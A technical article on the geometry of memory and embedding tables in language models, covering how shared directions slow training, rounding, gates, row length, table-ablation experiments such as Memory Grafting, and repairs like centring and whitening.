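Suppose a model predicts a number from the fetched row *x* as *w*·*x* and trains *w* by gradient descent on the squared error. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derives what happens along each principal direction. After *t* steps, the remaining error in *w* along direction *k* is

$$(1-\eta\lambda_k)^t$$

times the initial error, where *η* is the step size and *λ*<sub>k</sub> is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. Early in training, each direction is therefore learned at a rate proportional to its *λ*<sub>k</sub>.

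If one direction holds 90% of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, each weak direction has 0.1%, which is 1/900 of the strong direction's variance. With a step size of 1/*λ*<sub>1</sub>, the model learns the strong direction in a single step. Each step removes 1/900 of the remaining error along a weak direction, so halving that error takes about 620 steps and reducing it to 1% of its initial value takes about 4,100. Raising the step size helps little, because above 2/*λ*<sub>1</sub> the error along the strong direction grows.

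Here the *λ*<sub>k</sub> are uncentred averages, weighted by how often the model reads each row. Table A has a perfect effective rank after centring, but its shared vector still gives a ratio of 9,001. At that ratio, reducing the error in the weak directions to 1% would take about 41,000 steps, most of the 50,000 that Cheng and colleagues used to train their models with grafted tables. A narrow cone can therefore slow learning even when the centred diagnostics look ideal.

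These figures assume that every step uses all the data. In *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, Valeyre (2026) solved the case in which each step uses one fresh random example with Gaussian inputs. The total variance then limits the step size, so many weak directions also lower it. In the 90% example, Valeyre's condition implies that removing the strong direction would allow steps about 27 times as large, not 900. This factor grows with batch size, to about 450 for 100 examples and close to 900 for many thousands. Language models train on very large batches, so the higher figures are more relevant to them.

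A real model passes the projected row through further layers, which changes the order of learning. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analysed a two-layer linear network whose inputs had 21 times as much variance in one direction as in any other. The correct weights had a cosine of 0.3 with that direction. Their formula for the first phase of learning gives weights with a cosine of 0.99, so the network starts by learning almost entirely from the dominant direction. The loss stays flat, then drops sharply, and the weights turn towards the correct answer only afterwards. Watanabe and colleagues also found that a dominant direction improves generalisation when it lines up with the task.

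### What other optimisers change

Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update, which helps if the dominant direction is a single coordinate, because the weights that multiply that coordinate get large gradients and Adam scales them down.

Adam helps much less when the dominant direction runs diagonally across many coordinates. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) gives an example with two weights, where the loss is steep along (1, 1) and shallow along (1, −1). Both directions involve the two weights equally, so rescaling each weight separately cannot reduce this imbalance, and Adam is about as slow as gradient descent. Where the steep directions lined up with the coordinates, the paper found that Adam reduced the imbalance by factors of 16 to 887. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the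 same limitation as one reason for the interest in optimisers that work on whole matrices.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains that the optimizer Muon keeps the directions in a gradient matrix but gives them all the same strength. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that an idealised version learns the data's principal components at much more even rates than gradient descent does. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) studies a one-layer model of associative memory, the closest of the three settings to a memory table. In that model, Muon learns all items about equally well whatever their embeddings, whereas a simplified Adam can learn them unevenly when embeddings overlap.

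How much a shared direction slows training therefore depends on the optimizer. Cheng and colleagues trained their Engram models with Muon, except for the table's rows, which they trained with Adam. The models with grafted tables used a version of Adam throughout, so a shared direction spread across many coordinates would be more likely to slow their training. The largest-coordinate share helps to show whether Adam can correct the problem, though it is otherwise of little use for judging an address lookup.

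### Rounding can erase small differences

Grafted tables store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If one coordinate is close to 100 in every row and varies by only 0.1, every row stores exactly 100 there, and no later matrix can recover the differences in that coordinate. Other coordinates are unaffected, so a single coordinate with a large offset does the table little harm.

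A shared direction spread over all the coordinates is also mostly harmless when rows are rounded to bfloat16. When the rows have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, the offset in each coordinate is about ten times the standard deviation of the differences between rows, and rounding adds an error of at most about 0.05% of the variance of those differences. At a cosine of 0.9999, the error can reach about 5%. These figures are calculated from the number format, and they suggest that bfloat16 rounding matters only in extreme cases.

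Stronger compression leaves less room for error. Chen and colleagues compressed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's memory to between one and three bits per number. They also tested using the compressed rows only to compute the model's gates, or only to compute its values.

| Bits per number | Error, as a share of squared row length | PopQA change, gates only | PopQA change, values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 26.9% | +0.08 points | −4.03 points |
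| 2.13 | 7.2% | +0.15 points | −0.81 points |
| 3.19 | 1.9% | +0.13 points | −0.19 points |

DeepSeek's rows have no strong shared direction, so an error of 7.2% of a row's squared length is also about 7.2% of what distinguishes that row from the others. In table A, only a tenth of each row's squared length distinguishes it from the others, so the same error would equal 72% of that part unless the compression scheme stored the shared vector separately.

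### A gate that ignores the row

The gate depends only on the angle between the hidden state and the key. If the projected keys are nearly parallel, the gate gets almost the same input from every row and can respond only to the context. Nearly parallel rows don't necessarily produce nearly parallel keys, because the key matrix can cancel a shared direction before normalisation.

How parallel two keys must be before the gate gives them nearly the same value depends on the hidden state. For two keys with 2,560 coordinates and a cosine of 0.99, swapping one for the other typically changes the original Engram gate by at most about 0.035 if the hidden state is unrelated to the difference between them. If the hidden state points exactly along that difference, the swap moves the gate from 0.97 to 0.03. At a cosine of 0.9999, a swap with the hidden state in that direction moves the gate only from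 0.59 to 0.41. These numbers come from the gate formula alone, and they imply that normalised keys must be extremely close before the gate gives both nearly the same value for every hidden state.

Trained gates seem to use little of the information in a row. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's key matrix has an effective rank of 1.2 to 2.4, reading each row almost entirely along one or two of 256 directions, while the value matrix has an effective rank of 230 to 252. This fits the compression results, in which one-bit rows gave nearly the same gates but much worse values. A memory can evidently work well even when its keys have a low effective rank.

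Among rows that the model read at least five times, the row's identity explained 67–98% of the variance in the logarithm of those gates' strength. This probably overstates the key's influence, because a row's identity also determines the latest tokens, which shape the hidden state, especially in an early layer. The highest figures also come from question prompts that repeat the same examples, and with only five readings per row, grouping pure noise by row would explain up to a fifth of the variance.

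A gate can also learn a poor preference even when the table has not collapsed. In Lin's small models, the gate favoured frequent phrases early in training, when the model predicted the tokens after them better than those after rare phrases. It kept favouring them after that advantage reversed. Positions with gates above 0.8 had an average loss of 5.28, against 3.90 for positions with gates between 0.2 and 0.4. Lin interprets this as a mismatch, but a high loss may only mean that a position is hard to predict, which is where a memory could help most. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in DeepSeek's much larger model, where rare phrases tend to get larger gates.

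### Rows of very different length

Engram normalises the key but not the value, so a row's length affects the size of its update. If two rows point the same way but one is ten times as long, the longer row's update is ten times as large. The gate cannot correct this difference, because both rows have the same normalised key and therefore the same gate in any given context.

Joining 24 rows into one vector, as Engram does, also lets one long row dominate the result. If one row is ten times as long as each of the others, it holds 81% of the joined vector's squared length. The other 23 rows, which are supposed to distinguish phrases that collide in one table, share the remaining 19%.

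Long rows can also slow down training. The total variance in Valeyre's limit is the average squared length of the uncentred inputs. If one lookup in 50 returned a row 30 times as long as the rest, that average would rise 19-fold, and the largest stable step for single examples would shrink by at least about the same factor.

Differences in row length can be useful in a trained table. Chen and colleagues found that frequently read rows in DeepSeek's table tend to be shorter, with a rank correlation of −0.45 between length and read count for two-token phrases. On PopQA, rows with more than 1,000 reads in a sample of web text served 32% of the two-token lookups in the first memory layer. Their share fell to 11% after weighting by the gate, and to 3.8% after also accounting for row length. Normalising the values would remove these learned differences in length.

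The rows of a grafted table keep their lengths from the donor model, where those lengths served another purpose. Cheng and colleagues run the donor on each phrase by itself and store the hidden state of the last token. Because the donor has its own tokeniser, a phrase that is two tokens for the new model can be a single token for the donor. Unless the donor's tokeniser adds a start marker, that token comes first in the text, where many models produce massive activations. This could make a few rows far longer than the rest, though that is a conjecture about the method, not a measured effect.

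### Measuring discriminability directly

One direct way to test how well an address lookup distinguishes phrases is to train a linear classifier to recover a phrase's tokens from the fetched vector, then score it on phrases it did not see in training. The new phrases matter because a flexible enough classifier could memorise which row belongs to which phrase, however closely the rows are bunched.

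A test closer to the model's own task is to predict which token usually follows the phrase, using counts from a large text collection. Two phrases with the same usual next token can share a vector without much harm, and this test doesn't penalise the table for that.

Fitting each predictor twice would help. An exact least-squares fit shows whether a linear map can extract the information from the rows. A second fit with the model's own optimiser, step size and number of steps shows whether training would learn that map in time. If only the exact fit succeeds, the problem is slow learning. If neither does, the information may be missing, or extracting it may require a nonlinear map.

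Tests inside a finished model need a suitable comparison. Cheng and colleagues showed that their grafted memory has open gates, adds a sizeable vector to the hidden state and changes the predicted tokens. A single constant vector added at every matched phrase could produce all three results. Replacing each fetched row with the table's average row, or with another phrase's row, would show how much the differences between rows contribute to the predictions. Making the same replacement only in the key, while holding the hidden state fixed, would separate the row's effect on the gate from the context's effect.

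## What have experiments on memory tables found?

No published experiment seems to have shown that a collapsed table makes a worse memory. In one comparison of grafted tables with very different shapes, the most collapsed table gave the smallest gain, but the differences in score were small and could have had other causes. Experiments that alter the rows of a finished model have given clearer results. They show that these models depend heavily on the differences between rows, and that row length also matters.

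### Memory Grafting

A model with an Engram memory has to learn every row from scratch, so training a large table takes a lot of compute. In *Memory Grafting* (May 2026), Cheng and colleagues instead filled the table with hidden states from an already trained model, the donor, and kept them frozen. They built two tables by saving the last token's hidden state for each of three million frequent phrases, one table from a layer about 10% of the way through the donor and the other from a layer about 60% of the way through. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the donor, a table is about 12 GB and takes only about three GPU-hours to build.

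The new model reads one table in its first layer and the other in its twelfth. At each position, it fetches the row for the longest listed phrase that ends there, and the row enters the model through a key, a value and a gate, as in Engram. If no listed phrase matches, the model reads an ordinary hashed Engram table trained along with its other weights.

Cheng and colleagues compared these models with two baselines. One is a plain mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The other adds an Engram table to the same design. Models with a memory had fewer experts, so that none had more trainable parameters than the plain one. The table shows scores for models with 0.92 billion trainable parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens.

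| Model | Average of nine benchmarks | BoolQ | LAMBADA | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 45.62 | 55.93 | 31.88 | 44.33 |
| Engram | 45.03 | 46.97 | 32.27 | 44.79 |
| Grafted from GLM-4.7-Flash | 45.83 | 53.03 | 34.37 | 44.93 |
| Grafted from DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.42 | 56.64 | 32.52 | 45.15 |
| Grafted from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 46.98 | 58.10 | 33.73 | 45.59 |

They also trained larger models, with 2.8 billion trainable parameters, on 100 billion tokens, using only the Qwen3.5 donor. The grafted model averaged 53.86, against 52.43 for Engram and 51.95 for the plain baseline, and scored highest on all nine benchmarks.

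Cheng and colleagues compared the shapes of the six tables by measuring samples of 1,024 to 10,000 rows from each. The tables from Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite had effective ranks in the hundreds, no dominant direction and rows of similar length. GLM's table from layer 4 had a low effective rank. In its table from layer 28, one direction accounted for nearly all the variance, and row lengths varied widely. Samples of this size are large enough to reveal such a collapse, so the difference between the donors is real.

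The Qwen3.5 tables are surprisingly spread out, given how concentrated the hidden states of the older Qwen3-8B were on running text. The grafted tables may avoid this concentration because each phrase counts only once and the stored token is rarely the first in its text, the position where extreme values are most common.

### Does collapse explain GLM's small gain?

Cheng and colleagues infer that many GLM phrases return nearly collinear vectors, which makes the memory worse at telling phrases apart and helps to explain its small gain. But they didn't change a table's geometry while keeping the donor model the same. The three donors also differ in size, training data and tokeniser, so any other weakness of GLM's hidden states would fit the results equally well. With only three donors, even a property unrelated to the scores would be most pronounced in the lowest-scoring donor a third of the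 time by chance.

The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues trained another pair of baselines for a separate test, with the same reported parameter count and number of training tokens. The plain baseline scored 45.37 instead of 45.62, and Engram scored 44.54 instead of 45.03. Minor differences in setup may explain part of these shifts of 0.25 and 0.49 points. But GLM's lead of 0.21 points over the plain baseline is smaller than both shifts, and its deficit of 0.59 points to DeepSeek-V2-Lite is only slightly larger than the second.

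About two thirds of that deficit comes from one benchmark, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. About 62% of its answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score higher than all five models in the table. Differences between scores of 47 and 58 may therefore mostly reflect how strongly each model favors one answer. Without BoolQ, the three donors keep the same order, but GLM is only 0.22 points behind DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

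The GLM tables also gave the best result on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The score of 34.37 was 2.5 points above the plain baseline and 0.6 above the Qwen3.5 donor. One first place among nine benchmarks could be luck, but the result would be surprising if the rows were too similar for the model to use.

Another experiment used Qwen3.5 as the donor throughout and varied only the layer that supplied the rows. Rows from around layer 6 reduced the training loss most, and rows from deeper layers could increase it. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that early layers encode the wording of a phrase, which a small model can use, while deeper layers hold more abstract features tied to the donor's later computation. The Qwen3.5 tables from layers 8 and 24 both had effective ranks in the hundreds, so rows can apparently become less useful with depth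 without collapsing to a low effective rank. The same mismatch between the donor's features and the small model might explain GLM's result.

The deeper table may not matter much. When the new model read only one grafted table, from layer 6 of Qwen3.5, in its first layer, it scored 1.21 points above its plain baseline, compared with a gain of 1.36 points with two tables. If GLM's tables behave similarly, its nearly one-directional table from layer 28 had little influence on the score, and any harm came mainly from the milder collapse at layer 4.

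GLM's rows may also be less alike than its first principal component suggests, because a few very long rows can hold most of a table's variance. This is plausible because row length varies widely at layer 28. Scaling all rows to length 1 and measuring the effective rank again would test this.

One could test the inference more directly by shrinking the weaker directions of the Qwen3.5 table until its variances match GLM's, then training the same model on it. This would change the table's geometry while keeping the donor's knowledge nearly the same.

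The comparison with Engram doesn't isolate the effect of what the grafted rows contain. Cheng and colleagues suspect that hash collisions in the small model's limited table held Engram back. A grafted model gives each of the three million most common phrases its own row and uses the hashed table only for the rest, so some of its gain could come from having fewer collisions. Giving the same phrases frozen random rows would show how much.

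### Random rows in an image generator

Filling the memory table with frozen random rows did surprisingly little harm to an image generator. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to a model that generates an image as a 16 × 16 grid of tokens, one at a time. The memory looks up the last two and the last three tokens, as it would in text. In one version, they filled the table with random Gaussian numbers, never updated them, and trained the rest of the model as usual.

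Wang and colleagues scored the results by FID, which measures how far the generated images as a group differ from real ones, with lower scores being better. The model with a learned table scored 2.43 and the one with random rows 2.53. On the Inception Score, which rewards varied and recognisable images, the model with random rows did better, scoring 285 against 259. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the extra pathway through the network, and little from the contents of the rows.

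A random table has no learned content, but almost all of its rows are nearly at right angles to one another. The fetched vector therefore identifies the recent tokens, and the trained projections can learn to use that information. The experiment shows that distinct rows are enough in this model, but not what would happen if all the random rows pointed the same way.

The result probably does not carry over to factual memory in language models. The image generator without memory had an FID of 2.02, better than every version with Engram, so a learned table had little to add. With a random table, the model has to store anything it learns about a particular phrase in its shared weights. Those have far too few parameters to hold the facts about obscure people and works that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash seems to store across 768 million rows.

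Wang and colleagues also changed the lookups of the trained model that had a learned table. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more.

| Change to the finished model's lookups | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Row numbers computed from another image of the same class | 0.215 |
| Row numbers computed from an image of a different class | 0.216 |
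| Row numbers computed from a random image | 0.321 |
| Every lookup sent to the same row | 2.27 |
| Learned rows replaced with random numbers | 4.03 |

Using rows meant for another image changed the predictions, but it made no difference whether that image came from the same class. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the memory retrieves content. The fourth line, where every position receives the same row, is more informative about address lookup because it removes every difference between rows. The damage was about ten times as great as with rows from another image. But the row was chosen arbitrarily, and the model had never received the same memory vector at every position, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

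### Average rows in deployed models

Using an average row is a gentler way to remove the differences between rows. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* replaces every row in three released language models' memory tables with the mean row of the table that its hash function reads. It then compares each altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's on six kinds of text, including web pages, code and several languages. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model.

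| Change to every row | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.773 | 0.308 | 2.89 |
| Replaced with the average row | 0.517 | 0.310 | 3.44 |
| Compressed to two bits per number | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.043 |

In DeepSeek's model, replacing every row with the average row does about a third less damage than emptying the table, so the model uses part of its memory as a constant. In Qwen's model the average row is no better than an empty table, and in LongCat's it is worse. Two-bit compression also changes every row, but it keeps most of the differences between rows and does far less damage. Most of what these memories contribute therefore depends on which row the model fetches. These results apply only to finished models, since a model trained with a constant row from the start would presumably learn to do without the missing information.

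None of the three tables has collapsed, so they can't show how much harm a collapse would do. Across whole tables, the effective rank is 152 to 158 out of 160 for Qwen and at least 239 out of 256 for the other two. The models differ in how much they depend on their tables. Without its table, LongCat's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falls from 80.8% to 28.5%, close to guessing, while Qwen's falls only from 86.8% to 85.9%. LongCat's frequently read rows are also the most evenly spread of the three and Qwen's the least, but with only three models this could easily be a coincidence.

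The drop in score from emptying a table also depends on the test. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* gives DeepSeek's model a score of 44.2 on PopQA with its memory and 20.9 without, while Chen and colleagues report 52.4 and 15.6 for the same model. The first paper used 5,000 questions, drawn equally from five levels of popularity, with three worked examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues used all 14,267 questions with 15 examples and a slightly different scoring rule. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the original model also scores higher on Chen and colleagues' rarest quarter of questions (42%) than on the rarest fifth in the other paper (34%). Scores are therefore not comparable between the two papers, although the comparisons within each remain valid.

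### Row length and reconstruction error

Compression experiments also show whether a model is more sensitive to the direction of its rows or to their length. The method in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* stores a short code for each row's approximate direction and a separate number for its length. If the original row has length *r* and the decoded direction has cosine *c* with the true one, then giving the decoded row length *g* produces a squared error of

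$$(g-rc)^2+r^2(1-c^2)$$

The error is smallest when *g* = *rc*, which shortens the row. At two bits per number, the error is about 7% of the squared length, so *c* is about 0.963 and the best-fitting row is 3.7% shorter than the original. Restoring the full length *r* increases the squared error by about 2%.

The restored rows nevertheless gave predictions closer to the original model's, with the same codes and storage. The KL divergence fell by 8% for LongCat and 6% for Qwen. For DeepSeek it fell by only 1%, and on separate test texts the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. At 1.5 bits per number, the reduction grew to 13% for LongCat and 2% for DeepSeek but shrank to 5% for Qwen.

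A likely reason is that shortening affects every row in the same way, so each lookup contributes slightly too little. Errors in direction differ from row to row and can partly cancel when the model combines several rows. A further test on Qwen supports this explanation. When errors of equal size were added to every fetched row, those that changed only the direction moved the predictions 14% less than those that changed only the length.

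In the same test, errors along the 16 directions most amplified by Qwen's value matrix changed the memory's output 1.6 times as much as errors along the 16 least amplified, but changed the model's predictions slightly less. The layers after the memory do not seem to be most sensitive to its strongest directions.

It is hard to predict from a table's statistics how the model will behave. One study examined Google's Gemma models, which have a table in each layer with one row per token. Some rows have a few extreme values, which are hard to compress, and rotating the rows before compression spreads these values out. Before testing the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 E4B, the study predicted from its tables that rotation would cut the KL divergence to 21% of its unrotated value. Rotation cut it only to 88%, even though the study had predicted the effect on the rows' own error almost exactly.

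They traced the difference to how sensitive the models are to particular layers. Compressing only the tenth layer's table, without rotation, gave a KL divergence of 0.121 in the base model and 0.004 in the instruction-tuned version. The two tables have similar statistics, so similar geometry can matter about 30 times as much in one model as in another.

### Frequently read rows count for little

A model's gates add another step between the stored rows and their effect. In *Let the Gate Decide* (October 2026), Chen and colleagues estimate how much an error in one fetched row would matter by

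$$\text{importance}=G\times\tau\times\lVert e\rVert^2$$

where *G* is the sum of the squared gates at that position, *τ* measures how strongly the value matrix amplifies rows from that hash table, and ‖*e*‖ is the row's length. In DeepSeek's model, frequently read rows tend to have both small gates and short lengths. The correlation between gate and read count was negative in all 18 combinations of text type, layer and phrase length that they tested, though it ranged from −0.63 to only −0.02.

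By this measure, two-token rows read more than 1,000 times in a sample of text account for only 3.8% of the importance on PopQA questions in the first memory layer. Rows never read in that sample account for 23%, although they serve only 14% of the two-token lookups.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether their estimate predicts accuracy. They compressed DeepSeek's rows to about one bit per number and tried different rules for choosing which 41% of the lookups got a second bit.

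| Lookups that receive the second bit | PopQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.5 |
| Those reading the most frequently read rows | 49.5 |
| A random selection | 49.8 |
| Those with the highest importance, using the typical gate for each row | 50.2 |
| Those with the highest importance, using the actual gate | 51.4 |
| All | 51.5 |

Choosing by frequency did worse than choosing at random for two models, three compression methods and two limits on the average number of bits read per lookup. This is surprising for Qwen, because *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* found that its frequently read rows tend to be longer. Small gates presumably outweigh the extra length.

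When measuring a table's geometry, weighting rows by how often the model reads them improves on counting each row once, but it ignores the gate, which controls how much of each row enters the hidden state. A better diagnostic would weight each row by the sum of its squared gate values over a sample of text.

The importance is also concentrated in a small number of lookups. In DeepSeek's second memory layer, the top 1% of lookups on PopQA prompts accounted for 54% of the importance. An effective rank averaged over millions of rows could be high even when the few rows behind a correct answer are poorly separated, or the reverse.

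The image generator, by contrast, needed a small contribution from its memory pathway but seemed to gain nothing from adjusting that contribution to context. When Wang and colleagues replaced the finished model's learned gate with a constant 0.10, the FID on a smaller sample improved slightly, from 4.89 to 4.49. A constant gate of 1 worsened the FID to 6.53, and a gate of 0 ruined the images, raising it to 115.

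### Gates that closed

The two Metis-1.6 models are at the other extreme: their gates closed during training. *Think Twice* reports that deleting the larger model's 1.77 billion memory parameters changed its loss on held-out text by less than 0.001 nats. For comparison, emptying DeepSeek's table changed its predictions by 0.773 nats in KL divergence.

Gate closing can reinforce itself. The update to a row is proportional to the gate *α*, so the rows learn more slowly as the gate closes. The signal that could reopen the gate is proportional to *α*(1 − *α*), so it fades too. If a gate closes early in training, the rows stay close to their random starting values. The table would then pass all the usual diagnostics, with a high effective rank, no dominant direction and low nearest-neighbour cosines, even though the model had stopped using it.

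Metis-1.6 is weak evidence about hashed memories in general. One researcher built it, and an audit during training found that the code had never run the intended optimiser. The attention matrices, for example, trained with a version of Adam. The technical report says all its architectural conclusions depend on this. Collision noise in the small tables may also have helped to close the gates.

### Tables that share structure between rows

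Two recent designs that force rows to share structure do well, which suggests that closely related rows are not a defect in themselves. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of both designs, TN-gram replaces Engram's hashed tables with a tensor decomposition and matches Engram's validation loss with 20–27% fewer memory parameters. FactorEngram builds each row from a few entries in a shared dictionary of vectors, with a separate gate for each dictionary vector, and improves quality with the same number of parameters.

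TN-gram is "low-rank" in a different sense from a collapsed table. A decomposition of this kind computes the row for the token pair (*a*, *b*) as

$$e_{ab}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_{ar}\,B_{br}\,c_r$$

where *A*<sub>ar</sub> and *B*<sub>br</sub> are numbers learned for each token and *c*<sub>r</sub> is a vector as long as a row. The smallest number of terms *R* that reproduces the table is its tensor rank. It measures how simply a row follows from the tokens in its phrase. Effective rank ignores the tokens and counts the directions along which the rows vary.

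A table can have a high effective rank and a low tensor rank, or the reverse. For example, a table could have rows with 256 coordinates and *R* = 256, with each *c*<sub>r</sub> pointing along its own coordinate axis and every *A*<sub>ar</sub> and *B*<sub>br</sub> chosen at random from 1 and −1. Each row is then a random-looking list of 1s and −1s, and the table's effective rank is about 256, the highest possible. Its tensor rank is at most 256, while a table of arbitrary rows for all pairs of DeepSeek's 99,092 merged tokens would need more than 12 million terms.

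Conversely, if every row is the same vector multiplied by an arbitrary number for each pair, the effective rank is 1, but the tensor rank can be as high as 99,092. TN-gram's success therefore doesn't show whether a memory can work with a low effective rank. The rows in FactorEngram can also use every available direction if the dictionary does.

Sharing structure seems to help mainly when it is present during training. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* took Qwen's finished table, stored the mean row and the four strongest principal components separately, and compressed what remained. At 2.5 bits per number, this gave a KL divergence of 0.0188, worse than the roughly 0.0144 the ordinary code would give at the same size. In artificial tables, a similar approach began to help only when 16 directions held nearly half of the rows' squared length, compared with 10–33% in the frequently read rows of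 the deployed tables. TN-gram probably benefits because training on one phrase also adjusts the rows of other phrases that contain the same tokens, including rare ones.

A third design, Lngram, computes row numbers from the model's hidden states instead of the tokens. Chen and colleagues report that it also improves quality with the same number of parameters. Here the distribution of the hidden states can again affect which row the model fetches, because contexts with similar hidden states may receive the same row number.

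## Does repairing the geometry help?

Repairs help most with models that weren't trained for cosine similarity. In a recent comparison, removing a single shared direction raised the scores of encoders built for search by less than one percentage point, and whitening, the strongest repair, lowered the scores of all five encoders tested. Nobody seems to have published a test of these repairs on a phrase memory that a language model reads by address.

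### Four operations on the rows

Each repair replaces every row *x* with a new row *x*′. In the formulas below, *μ* is the mean row, *u*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th principal component (a unit vector) and *λ*<sub>k</sub> is the variance along it.

$$\text{centring: }x'=x-\mu\qquad\qquad\text{length normalisation: }x'=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

$$\text{removing the top }D\text{ components: }x'=x-\mu-\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(u_k\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,u_k$$

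$$\text{whitening: }x'_k=\frac{u_k\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}$$

Mu and Viswanath introduced component removal for word vectors in 2018 and called it all-but-the-top. Su and colleagues applied whitening to sentence vectors in 2021. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so it shrinks high-variance directions and enlarges low-variance ones.

The table shows what each operation does to the two artificial tables from the section on measurement. In table A, all rows share one long vector. In table B, each row points in one of the two directions along a shared line, chosen by coin flip. The effective rank is the entropy version without centring, which detects both faults.

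| Repair | Table A: nearest-neighbour cosine | Table A: effective rank | Table B: nearest-neighbour cosine | Table B: effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| Length normalisation | 0.91 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| Centring | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| Removing one component | 0.10 | 999 | 0.10 | 999 |
| Whitening | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

Centring is enough for table A. Whitening it after centring multiplies every row by about 32, which changes no cosine. In table B, component removal deletes the coin flip, while whitening keeps it as one of 1,000 coordinates, where it contributes a thousandth of each row's squared length.

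Length normalisation does nothing here because the rows already have nearly equal lengths. It helps when a few very long rows dominate the variance, but it should come after centring. The rows (11, 0) and (9, 0) from the first section both become (1, 0) if we normalise first, and no later step can separate them. If we centre first, they become (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

A large drop in mean cosine after whitening doesn't prove that whitening was necessary. *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (2026) reports that whitening 28 vectors describing the network behaviour of devices cut their mean cosine from 0.948 to 0.073, but raised their effective rank only from 23.1 to 26.5, out of a maximum of 28. The main problem was that the vectors lay in a narrow cone, so centring alone might have produced most of the drop in mean cosine.

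### Removing one shared direction

Subtracting the mean *μ* from every row *x*, but not from the query *q*, never changes a ranking by inner product, because *q*·(*x* − *μ*) = *q*·*x* − *q*·*μ* and the last term is the same for every row. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses the same fact about a language model's output vectors, where centring shifts every token's score by the same amount and so leaves the softmax output unchanged. Centring can change a ranking by cosine, because it changes the rows' lengths and cosine divides by those lengths.

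Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared centring with a similar repair that removes each vector's whole component along the mean direction. They estimated the mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, applied each repair to both queries and documents, and rescaled the resulting vectors to length 1. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, on 333 to 462 tasks per encoder.

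| Encoder | Length of mean vector | Subtract the mean | Remove the mean direction | Centre, remove one component | Whiten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

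The gains are small and mostly follow the length of the mean vector. Removing a random direction changed nothing.

In a larger test with 38 encoders, removing the mean direction consistently improved classification for 29 and consistently damaged it for none. Document search improved for 22 and got worse for four, but five Snowflake models accounted for about four fifths of the total gain. Ren and colleagues say they favoured encoders with long mean vectors after seeing early results, so the counts overstate how often the repair would help a typical encoder.

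Removing the mean direction worked better than subtracting the mean in document search for 35 of the 38 encoders. Ren and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated mean. If the estimate is slightly too long, subtraction takes too much from every vector, while removal depends only on the estimate's direction. But with 100,000 unit vectors, the sampling error has a length of at most about 0.003, which seems far too small to matter when the means have lengths of 0.19 to 0.85.

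A likelier reason is that vectors contain different amounts of the common direction. Suppose the average amount is 3, and a query has 4, a relevant row has 1 and an irrelevant row has 3. The rest of each vector has length 1, and its inner product with the rest of the query is 0.6 for the relevant row and 0 for the irrelevant one. After the average is subtracted, the relevant row has a cosine of −0.44 with the query and the irrelevant row has 0, so the ranking is wrong. After the common direction is removed entirely, the cosines are 0.6 and 0, so the ranking is right.

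Removing the mean direction and removing the top component also gave nearly the same scores, although the two directions were almost at right angles in three of the five encoders. Component removal starts by subtracting the mean, which helps explain the similar scores, since that step alone accounts for most of any gain in four of the five encoders.

### Why whitening looks both good and bad

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents whitening as a simple and effective fix, and warns that search rankings become nearly random when all cosines exceed 0.7. The warning is wrong as a general rule, since e5-base-v2 ranked documents very well even though its embeddings lay in an extremely narrow cone. Experiments do support whitening, but mostly on older models.

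Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned BERT as two search models, ColBERT and RepBERT, and whitened the resulting vectors. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, ColBERT's score rose from 0.590 to 0.630 and RepBERT's from 0.330 to 0.406. Gains on the other two collections ranged from about 5% for ColBERT to 23% for RepBERT. The improvement also held on collections that the models had not trained on.

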